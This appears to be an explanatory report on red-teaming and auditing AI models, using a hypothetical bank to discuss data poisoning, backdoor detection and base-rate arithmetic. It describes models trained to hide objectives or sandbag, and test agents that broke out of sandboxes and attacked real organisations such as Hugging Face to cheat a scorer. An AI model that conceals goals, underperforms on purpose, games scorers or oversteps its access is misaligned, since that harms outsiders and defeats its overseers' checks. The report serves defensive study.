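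If the testers find something alarming, they usually can't tell from the model's answers whether somebody planted it. Whatever they find, the bank still needs to test its own systems to check whether one employee acting alone can change the training data.

### Microsoft's eight lessons

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had conducted by October 2024, on over 100 products. For each attack, the team records the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. The actor may be an ordinary user who runs into a fault by accident. In the bank example, the five entries would be the training pipeline, the employee, an edit after approval, loose storage permissions, and customers' losses.

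Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with the possible impact and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. This requires knowing what the system can do and where people will use it, which is the first of their eight lessons. For example, the same model poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories.

The second lesson from Microsoft's testers is that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. A product usually contains databases, filters and ordinary software as well as a model, and an attacker can combine weaknesses in several of them. The testers got into one AI video-processing service through an outdated software component, which engineers then updated and isolated from the network. This case supports another of their lessons, that language models make existing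 security risks worse and add new ones.

The team also distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that is useful for comparing models but covers only harms that are already defined. Red-teamers can look for new kinds of harm. For instance, Microsoft's team connected a language model to speech software to test whether the two together could run a telephone scam from end to end.

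Microsoft's free tool PyRIT helps testers cover more cases by automatically generating prompts, running attacks and scoring the answers. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, testers also need to repeat each prompt many times to estimate how often it fails. In a test for gender bias, they sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless insist on human judgement. They found automatic scoring adequate for obvious hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they relied on specialists. They also warn that harms such as bias are common but difficult to measure, since people disagree about what counts.

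"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products", a paper from Microsoft, concludes that the work of securing AI systems is never finished. Microsoft doesn't expect to make a model unbreakable, so it tries to make an attack cost more than it is worth. For its Phi-3 models, testers repeatedly looked for flaws and developers fixed what they found.

This is Microsoft's account of its own work, and it gives no figures for how many flaws the team found or missed. None of its five case studies involves sabotage during training. The bank can use the methods, especially working backwards from the harm, but Microsoft's experience isn't evidence that such a team would catch a saboteur.

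### How Google's team works, and its move to automation

Google reserves "red-teaming" for an exercise in which someone plays an attacker pursuing a specific goal from start to finish. Fabian and Crisp call the search for individual prompts that produce bad output "adversarial testing", and expect a product's engineers to do it themselves. By Google's definition, much of what other companies call red-teaming would count as routine quality control.

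The Google team aims to assess what an attack would do to users and products, find out how an attacker might get around new defences, improve detection, and make developers and managers aware of the risks. Detection exercises also give defenders practice in handling an attack. Fabian and Crisp reported that ordinary security controls, such as locking down systems and models, can significantly reduce the risk from poisoning and backdoors. That is encouraging for the bank, which can afford such controls, but Fabian and Crisp gave no measurements. They also warned that some of the problems red teams find have no simple fix.

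By August 2026 the head of the team wanted much more automation. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, argues that defenders' biggest blind spot is an attacker who uses AI agents, because the attack may be over before a human analyst has read the first alert. He recommends that red teams build their own attacking agent by automating one part of a manual exercise at a time. He also asks defenders whether they can tell a malicious agent from the ones their colleagues use legitimately, whether their systems detect it quickly enough, and whether the response has to wait for a person.

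Fabian, who runs red teams, concedes that there is little concrete intelligence about what real attackers are building, so this is a forecast. His last question is still a good one for the bank. If pausing training requires a signature from someone who is asleep, an exercise at two in the morning will expose the problem. An automated red team also needs especially careful containment, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

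### Too late and too narrow?

In July 2025, Majumdar and colleagues objected that AI companies mostly test what they have already built. They traced red-teaming to Prussian war games and argued that its purpose was to challenge a plan before anyone committed to it. In their view, both cybersecurity and AI teams had reduced it to looking for ways to break things.

Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the project needs AI at all and how an adversary might exploit it. During the data and development stages, it would examine who can change the training data, where the data came from, and whether someone could tamper with the code or with software from outside suppliers. At retirement, it would check what happens to old data and backups. A blue team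 would work alongside the red team throughout. Majumdar and colleagues would still test the model itself, using what they learned about the wider system to choose the tests.

Their paper argues for a seven-stage programme but includes no experiment to show that it finds more than a good test at the end. That would be a serious gap for most faults, but the case for starting early is still strong for tampering, because an altered record is much easier to deal with before training. They also note that most AI experts fail to consider insiders, whom a test of the finished product would barely cover. A small bank can't afford seven full exercises, but it could spend an afternoon discussing the design and save its money for testing the data controls.

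Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming lacks discipline and should become a branch of cyber red-teaming, which has decades of practice. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

Part of the evidence comes from an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the exercise, a scan of the surrounding systems, or an attack through conventional software. The review covered only published papers, and company teams do a great deal that they never publish. Google's AI and cyber red teams, for example, work together.

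Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to write explicit threat models and to agree on duties with the organisation they test. The organisation would define the scope, legally protect people who test in good faith, and let them publish after a grace period. The red team would keep to the agreed limits and disclose its findings responsibly. Cyber teams would also have to learn that many weaknesses in AI models have no known patch, so a report may have to recommend protections around the model instead of a repair.

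Some researchers think AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own institutions, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it goes through a model or a password. This reply is convincing for tests of an organisation's systems, and CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent is a good example. It is less convincing when testers search a model for hidden behaviour, because they have no readable source code. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want to borrow from cybersecurity, admit that its practices may not transfer to probabilistic systems.

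The bank can use both proposals, with a broad discussion while it is still designing the assistant and a disciplined cyber exercise once there is data to protect.

### A contest to plant and find hidden behaviour

In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson proposes a contest to measure how well anyone can find behaviour that a model has already learned, which neither earlier proposal would show the bank. A red team tries to give a model hidden behaviour by poisoning its training data, and a blue team tries to detect or remove it. The red team wins if the model gets past the blue team and then behaves badly in use.

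The blue team's chances depend on the company's security. Davidson describes three situations, which he calls Plans A, B and C, and suggests how researchers might divide their effort among them.

| | Nobody can swap the released model | Auditors examine the trained model | Tamper-proof record of all training data | Suggested share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 40% |
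| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | About 55% |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No | About 5% |

Under Plan A, the blue team can filter the data before training and consult it again during the audit, while under Plan B it has only the model. Under Plan C, an attacker has a much easier route because he can replace the released model with one that the auditors never saw. Better auditing would not help with this, so Davidson gives Plan C little of the research effort. In January 2026, Davidson suspected that frontier companies were in the Plan C position.

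The contest itself alternates between the teams:

1. The organisers give the blue team the best available filters and audits, and then freeze them.
2. The red team tries to get hidden behaviour past these defences. If it fails, the organisers increase its access in steps. They may let it add data at more points in training, practise against the frozen defences, and finally examine the partly trained model.
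3. When the red team succeeds, the organisers freeze its method and let the blue team improve.
4. If the blue team now wins reliably, the red team gets another turn. If it can't, the organisers give it extra help, such as keeping the details of its filters secret.

Under Plan B, the blue team's extra help might be more computing power, the right to move last, or a hint about the hidden goal. The organisers might also give the blue team a win if it fails to find the behaviour but stops the model from doing harm in use.

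Freezing one side at a time lets researchers attribute a change in the result to the other side. It also shows which security measures are worth adopting. If the blue team loses under Plan B but wins once it can see the training data, a company has a reason to start recording that data well before the danger is serious.

In any such contest, the blue team may learn to beat only the red team it faces. Davidson wants techniques that also work against new attacks, so the organisers should save a fresh red team for the last round. They should also include some models that nobody has tampered with, because otherwise the blue team could win by declaring every model corrupt.

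The bank is already close to Plan A because it has hashes, signatures and logs for its own dataset. But if it starts from someone else's open-weight model, it has no record of that model's training data, so for that part of the training it is in Plan B at best.

### Finding 14 changes out of 20

To test its data controls, the bank gives the red team an employee's access to a replica of the training system, which contains only fictional customers. Over two weeks, the red team plants 20 harmless changes, such as a wrong opening time for a branch or a slightly different file name in the training settings. The controller has a sealed list of the changes so that someone can remove them all afterwards. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real exercise.

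| Kind of change | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Record altered after approval | 8 | 8 |
| Altered record submitted as a correction for a colleague to approve | 6 | 2 |
| Change to the training program's settings | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

The blue team found 14 of the 20 changes, or 70%. With so few changes, luck could have moved that figure a long way, so the bank should report a range as well. Suppose every change has the same chance *p* of being found, independently of the others. The probability of finding exactly *k* of them is

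C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* changes from 20. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of *p* at which the blue team would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 14 or more. The upper end is the value at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 14 or fewer. This gives a range of roughly 46% to 88%. If the bank repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated a range each time, at least 95% of the ranges would include the true detection rate.

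The range is so wide that the blue team might miss more than half of such changes or only one in eight. To halve the width, the bank would have to plant four times as many changes. If the blue team then found 56 out of 80, the detection rate would still be 70%, but the range would shrink to about 59% to 80%.

Small samples also make progress hard to prove. Suppose the bank improves its controls and the blue team finds 18 out of 20 next time, up from 14. If the improvements had no effect and the 32 discoveries were split between the two exercises by chance, a gain at least this large would still occur about 12% of the time. The bank has some evidence of progress, but it shouldn't announce that detection has risen from 70% to 90%.

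The breakdown is more useful than the total. The blue team found every record that the red team altered after approval, which is what the hash check is for, but only two of the six altered records that a colleague had approved. In its threat model, the bank guessed that an employee would get altered records past two reviewers with a probability of 0.1. If that were right, the chance of missing four or more out of six would be about 1 in 800. The observed rate of four in six would raise the employee's overall chance of success from 0.006 to 0.04. With only six changes, the 95% range for the proportion missed is wide, from about 22% to 96%. But even at 22%, the employee's chance would be about 0.013, more than twice what the bank had assumed, so the bank should fix the approval process first.

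The 70% figure applies only to these kinds of change, in this mixture, against a blue team that knew an exercise was coming, so the bank can't conclude that it would catch 70% of saboteurs. If the red team had planted only the kind that the hash check catches, the score would have been close to 100% with the same defences. The changes also may not have been independent. If one tired reviewer approved all four of the missed corrections, they amount to one failure, and the uncertainty is greater than calculated.

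The score also doesn't apply directly to an attacker who needs several changes to succeed. If an attacker needs three, and the blue team has an independent 70% chance of finding each, all three get through only 2.7% of the time. But if the defenders miss changes because of a single blind spot, an attacker who finds that blind spot could get all three through almost every time.

The exercise measures how well the blue team finds planted changes, so a good score doesn't show that the real dataset is clean. The most important result might be a twenty-first change that the controller can't match to the sealed list. If the blue team finds one, the bank should stop the exercise and treat the change as a possible attack.

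### Looking after the testers

People who test a model's safeguards may spend days getting it to describe violence, child abuse or suicide, which can be upsetting. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on how this work affects them. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, add that non-disclosure agreements often make it hard for outsiders to see what the work involves.

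The evidence is better for content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, and interviewed a US group of 45 people that included data labellers and technical support staff for comparison. About 26% of the moderators in each sample had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% had probable depression. In the US group, interviewers rated post-traumatic symptoms as much more severe among moderators than among the comparison workers. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture also tended to be more depressed, so the amount of disturbing material is probably not the only problem.

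These rates don't transfer directly to red-teamers, who mostly see generated material and may do the work only occasionally. But *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming has its own hazard, because red-teamers have to think like the attacker and coax the material out, rather than judge what somebody else has made, as moderators do. Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

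Pendse and colleagues looked for remedies in other professions, including acting and conflict photography. They suggest that testers discuss how the work felt as well as which attacks succeeded, and take steps to leave the role behind, as actors do after playing a disturbing part. Using separate computer accounts for attack work can help testers keep the role separate. Managers can vary assignments and employ support staff who understand red-teaming. These precautions are sensible, but they are based on analogies with other professions and still need testing on red-teamers.

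Organizers can screen and warn participants before they see any of the material. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 South Koreans with degrees from less prestigious universities to look for prejudice against people like themselves. The recruitment notice disclosed the risk, and the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of traumatic stress and told them where to find counselling. The participants still experienced stress, but they also gained a sense of agency from protecting others. Each took part in only one session of two to two and a half hours, so the study didn't measure the effects of doing this work for months.

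*Going PLACES* (2026) describes an exercise in which the organisers warned student testers in person, gave them a list of psychological support services, and let them drop out at any time without consequences. Employees may find it harder to refuse an assignment because they fear it will affect their pay. An organisation can make refusal easier by letting testers swap assignments without giving a reason.

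The organisers can also reduce how much people have to read. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, automatic scoring works well for plainly hateful or sexual text, so a program can sort the obvious cases and leave people with the ones that need judgement.

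## Testing a trained model for hidden purposes

The bank has to test the finished assistant as well, because its exercise showed that its staff miss some altered records. If the bank builds on someone else's open-weight model, it also won't have seen part of the training.

An ordinary test, which asks a model questions and checks its answers, can miss a backdoor because a backdoored model answers almost every question normally. Suppose the assistant has learned from the employee's records to recommend his fund only to recently widowed customers who ask what to do with an inheritance. If one in 5,000 test conversations fits that description and the bank runs 2,000, there is a 67% chance that none fits. Even if one does, the tester sees a single recommendation of a real fund, which looks like ordinary advice.

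A secret loyalty can be just as hard to notice. In Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the models rarely detected one, although a search of the training data did turn up planted examples.

### Sleeper Agents

The safety training that developers usually give a model before release may not remove hidden behaviour that a saboteur planted earlier. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in their models and tested whether safety training would remove them. A range of methods failed to do so, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

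Adversarial training could make matters worse. In this method, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. According to the summary in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), this can teach a model to hide its trigger better. The developer would then trust the model more because it passed more tests, even though the backdoor was still there.

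The study showed that planted behaviour can survive safety training, but not that it always does. One of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted weakened with further training. Even so, the bank can't skip the search and rely on safety training to remove planted behaviour.

### What an audit adds

A model audit is a structured search of a trained model for behaviour or aims that its developer has not declared. The auditor can question the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings.

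Besides asking a model whether it has a secret, an auditor can write the first words of an answer and let the model continue, or have the model write the user's side of a conversation. A model that has learned to hide something in its own answers may hide it less well when it writes as the user. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When an AI auditor had these models write user messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

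Testers can search the training data for examples that could have taught the model something suspicious. For the bank, they might collect every conversation in which an adviser names a specific fund, then sort them by fund and by the customer's age.

Auditors examine a model's internal workings by recording its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits these into features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects. Sheshadri's team used one on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The features included AI governance and criticism of government, which the AI auditor could use to choose questions for the model. The auditor found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with this tool and in 1 of 16 without it.

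### The auditing game of March 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether human auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective. A red team gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model instead of doing what its developers want. The team then trained the model to conceal this objective. Four blue teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing what the red team had done to it.

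Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model about the objective never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could reveal it. The Foundation for American Innovation appears to be referring to this game when it says that auditors needed both the weights and the training data.

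Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and people can't play twice because they know the answer after the first game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how, in July 2025, the company had AI agents play the game many times instead. An agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning, and use tools that examine the model's internal workings. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often lost because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The data search and the internal tools were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

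AuditBench seems to suggest the opposite, since its most successful tools only prompted the model and did not examine its internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor no way to search the training data, so they could not measure what that would add. Some of their best prompting methods also need more control than an ordinary chat window allows, so the bank has another reason to prefer open weights, or to ask a closed model's developer for deeper access before signing the contract.

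The bank also needs to know how often auditors would wrongly conclude that a harmless model has a hidden purpose. The 2025 game couldn't show this because it included no harmless models.

### Saboteurs who hide and saboteurs who don't

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during tests. A malicious developer might train a model to do this so that evaluators approve a dangerous model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, and three were harmless models with odd habits that might confuse an auditor.

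The blue team, three or four people mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. This time it caught the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model.

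The extra training was more useful as a remedy. Training on one correctly answered test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But the training also improved some harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

A month later, an audit at Anthropic went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two benign ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. Random guessing would do that about once in 32 attempts.

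These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. That is probably the main reason for the better result, although the two audits also looked for different behaviour and used different methods. The Anthropic audit still needed a person, because the AI agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged damning conversations with the other two, but averaging the scores over thousands of conversations hid them. The bank's auditors should therefore read the worst conversations themselves rather than rely on the average score.

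Sheshadri and colleagues measured the effect of concealment more systematically. They built 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI auditor could make ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

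Success depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from written descriptions. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and most tools did worse than ordinary conversation. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so this test didn't measure false alarms either.

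### Scanning for backdoors

Some newer methods look for signs of tampering, so testers don't have to stumble on the trigger. Microsoft describes a scanner that looks for three of these signs. A backdoored model tends to focus on the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. It also tends to reveal fragments of its poisoned training data when prompted in the right way, and it often reacts to an incomplete version of the trigger. The scanner uses these signs to compile a ranked list of possible triggers.

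*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. These results look strong, but 13 is a small sample. The 95% range for the false-alarm rate, calculated by the method the bank used for its own exercise, runs from zero to about 25%. Microsoft also states that the scanner needs the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may therefore work less well in the bank's case, because the employee wants tailored investment advice, which would vary from customer to customer.

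Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tested something closer to his scheme. They fine-tuned models so that certain words or sentences kept appearing whenever the model did one particular task, such as writing verse, with no trigger phrase at all. Their audit compares the suspect model with the original it came from:

1. It gives both models the same text for 141 kinds of task and measures how much their predictions of the next word differ. It keeps the three tasks with the largest differences.
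2. It collects 90 responses from each model on those tasks and searches for wording that recurs in at least 60% of the suspect's responses and never appears in the original's.

The audit identified the correct task in 56 of 108 poisoned models and flagged one of 30 clean ones. Many of the poisoned models it missed had learned the behaviour only weakly. It identified the task in 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses.

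The bank could use this method, since it can keep a copy of the open-weight model it started from. It would have to include "advising older customers on savings" in its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. Running the second step on all 141 tasks did not solve the problem. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because a harmless phrase often recurs in at least one of so many tasks.

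### What an alarm is worth

When tampering is rare, even a false-alarm rate of a few per cent can mean that most flagged models are clean. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 model in 1,000 has a hidden purpose, and that an audit catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. Among a million models, the audit would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 49,950.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
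|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms, or about 1.8%, are correct. An alarm makes a hidden purpose about 18 times more likely than it was before the audit, but the starting probability was only 0.1%. If a model passes, the chance that it has a hidden purpose is 100 in 949,150, or about 1 in 9,500.

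Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are correct to about 47%. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.1%, researchers would have to run the audit on about 3,000 clean models without a single alarm, far more than the studies above used.

The starting figure matters as much. If the bank has found an unexplained change in its training data, it might put the chance of tampering at 1 in 10. An alarm from the same audit would then be right two times out of three, and a pass would leave about a 1 in 87 chance of tampering. A bank without logs has no good way to choose between these starting figures.

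### When the attacker has prepared for the audit

The reassuring figure of 1 in 9,500 assumes that the audit would catch this attacker's model 90% of the time. Researchers estimate such a rate from test models, and it may not apply to a model whose maker has studied the audit. If *p* is the chance of tampering before the audit, *d* the chance of detecting it and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a model which passes has a hidden purpose is

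*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose the employee can run the bank's audit himself and releases only a version that usually passes. If his preparation cuts *d* from 90% to 5%, his model sets off the alarm no more often than a clean one. The formula then gives 1 in 1,000, the same as the bank's starting estimate, so a pass gives the bank no information. If he can make sure that his model passes, the formula gives about 1 in 950, so a pass makes a hidden purpose very slightly more likely.

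An attacker who knows how a model will be tested can't always hide its purpose. Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model to imitate a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two differ. The second model isn't trained on the hidden behaviour, so it can't copy it. They also tested an attacker who knew the method but not which prompts the defender would use, and found that he couldn't suppress the warning signs without weakening the behaviour he wanted to hide. This is encouraging, but they tried only one strategy, and a real attacker could look for others.

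The bank can make it harder for the employee to prepare by choosing the audit late. It could fix the final weights and record their hash, then let an outside auditor pick one of ten methods at random. Suppose the employee has prepared for three of the methods, and this doesn't help him against the other seven. The chance of catching him is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 5%, or 64.5%, and a pass leaves about a 1 in 2,700 chance that the model has a hidden purpose. This is much less reassuring than 1 in 9,500, but the audit is still useful.

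### After an alarm

The bank should hold the release at the first alarm, even though the alarm is probably false. If an idle day costs $10,000 and a corrupted assistant costs $1 million, as assumed earlier, a 1.8% chance of corruption means an expected loss of about $18,000. That is more than the cost of a one-day delay to run a second test.

The second test should use a different method. In one clean model Sun and colleagues tested, the phrase "make sure" kept recurring after fine-tuning and set off a false alarm in all three runs of the audit. Repeating the same method would only have made the auditors more confident in their mistake. If the bank's second method has the same invented error rates but errs independently, another alarm raises the chance of tampering from 1.8% to about 24%, which by the same calculation could justify more than three weeks of delay. If the second test finds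 nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 530, still nearly twice what it was before the first audit.

The auditors should also run both tests on earlier checkpoints, which the bank has kept for this purpose. If there are 100 checkpoints and the behaviour persists once it appears, they can find where it began in at most seven rounds by testing the middle checkpoint and halving the range each time. If the behaviour was already in the model the bank downloaded, the employee is probably innocent and the bank needs a different starting model.

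Treutlein and colleagues report that the researcher in the Anthropic audit was more than 97% sure about each saboteur and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". The bank's auditor should be able to block a release outright.

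## Keeping red-team exercises from causing harm

An automated red team can harm people who have nothing to do with the exercise. If an organisation tells a capable AI agent to break into a simulated computer and the agent can reach the internet, the agent may break into someone's real computer. This happened several times in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged that models under test had attacked real people or companies.

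These incidents are relevant because the organisers worked much as a red team would. They gave a model an attacker's task, switched off some of its safeguards to see what it could do, and expected the attack to stay inside the test. None of the systems was designed to attack outsiders, and there is no sign that anyone had tampered with them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got online, exchanged information on an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this activity came from an internal research model that the company had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not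 intend to release.

About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past.

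The agents harmed outsiders. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories. They also misused an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

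OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning, but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, and METR did not check it. Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's three investigators, notes that they were not asked to assess how well the safeguards worked, so the account of what was missing comes mainly from OpenAI.

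### Four more disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that across six of these runs, Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. All six runs involved an environment supplied by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported a similar case, and Willison (2026) records another that Google later confirmed. AISI's case differed because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as its *Incident Report* explains.

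| System | Setting | Outside harm | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own hacking test, July | Break-in at Hugging Face, with stolen credentials, code and limited internal data | Cheating on very hard tasks, unknown software flaws, and missing safeguards |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Hacking tests with Irregular, from April | Break-ins at three organisations, one of which exposed several hundred rows of production data | A misunderstanding that left internet access on |
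| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's simulated networks, 25–28 July | 19 actions against real people and organisations, with no resulting harm found | Open internet access, difficult and sometimes faulty tasks, and no purpose-built monitoring |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Hacking test with Irregular | Break-in at one company and, according to an unnamed source, changes to its internal systems | An error by Irregular that left internet access on |
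| Google's Gemini | Test run by Irregular, May | Break-ins at three companies | Irregular blames internet access controls for most of its cases |

In the prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was false. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that its engineers had made up a company name for one target without realising it matched a real web domain.

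Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That is a fair description of the open connection, but two of the three models continued after writing in their reasoning that the targets might be real. The third and newest model stopped once it had evidence that they were real. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

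It is still unclear how many incidents there were, and The Record noted that Irregular had not given a total. Irregular describes the later disclosures as the same underlying issue and traces it to a single test scenario, but Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its three incidents. Models from four developers, including OpenAI, got out during Irregular's tests, so a testing team that several developers share can spread its mistakes to all of them along with its expertise.

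AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

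Nine runs out of 43 is about 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do such things elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents sometimes went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

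### A checklist for the organisers

An exercise with a capable agent needs controls that prevent harm to anyone outside the organisation, as well as the usual security controls that protect the organisation itself. Irregular says the available tools for preventing such harm are limited. These controls matter most when testers remove a model's usual safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in customer products made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely.

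Suppose the bank wants an AI agent to play its dishonest employee. Before starting, the organisers should go through these six points:

1. List the authorised targets, and block everything else. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look, and the company thinks clear limits might have prevented the incidents. Instructions alone are not enough, because some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably out of bounds and attacked it anyway. The network should therefore refuse any address that isn't on the list. The organisers should also check invented company names against real domains before every run, since people register new ones all the time.

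2. Ask someone who did not build the environment to verify that it is isolated. In Anthropic's case, trying to open a public web page from inside the test could have revealed the open connection. OpenAI had tested its environment, but the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that a failure of one doesn't open the way out.

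3. Give the agent a harmless stand-in for the dangerous goal. The bank's red team changed a branch's opening time instead of sending customers to a fraudulent fund, and an agent can do the same. If it gets out, it will be pursuing something trivial. Someone should also confirm that the task has a solution, and the instructions should let the agent stop and report that it can't find one.

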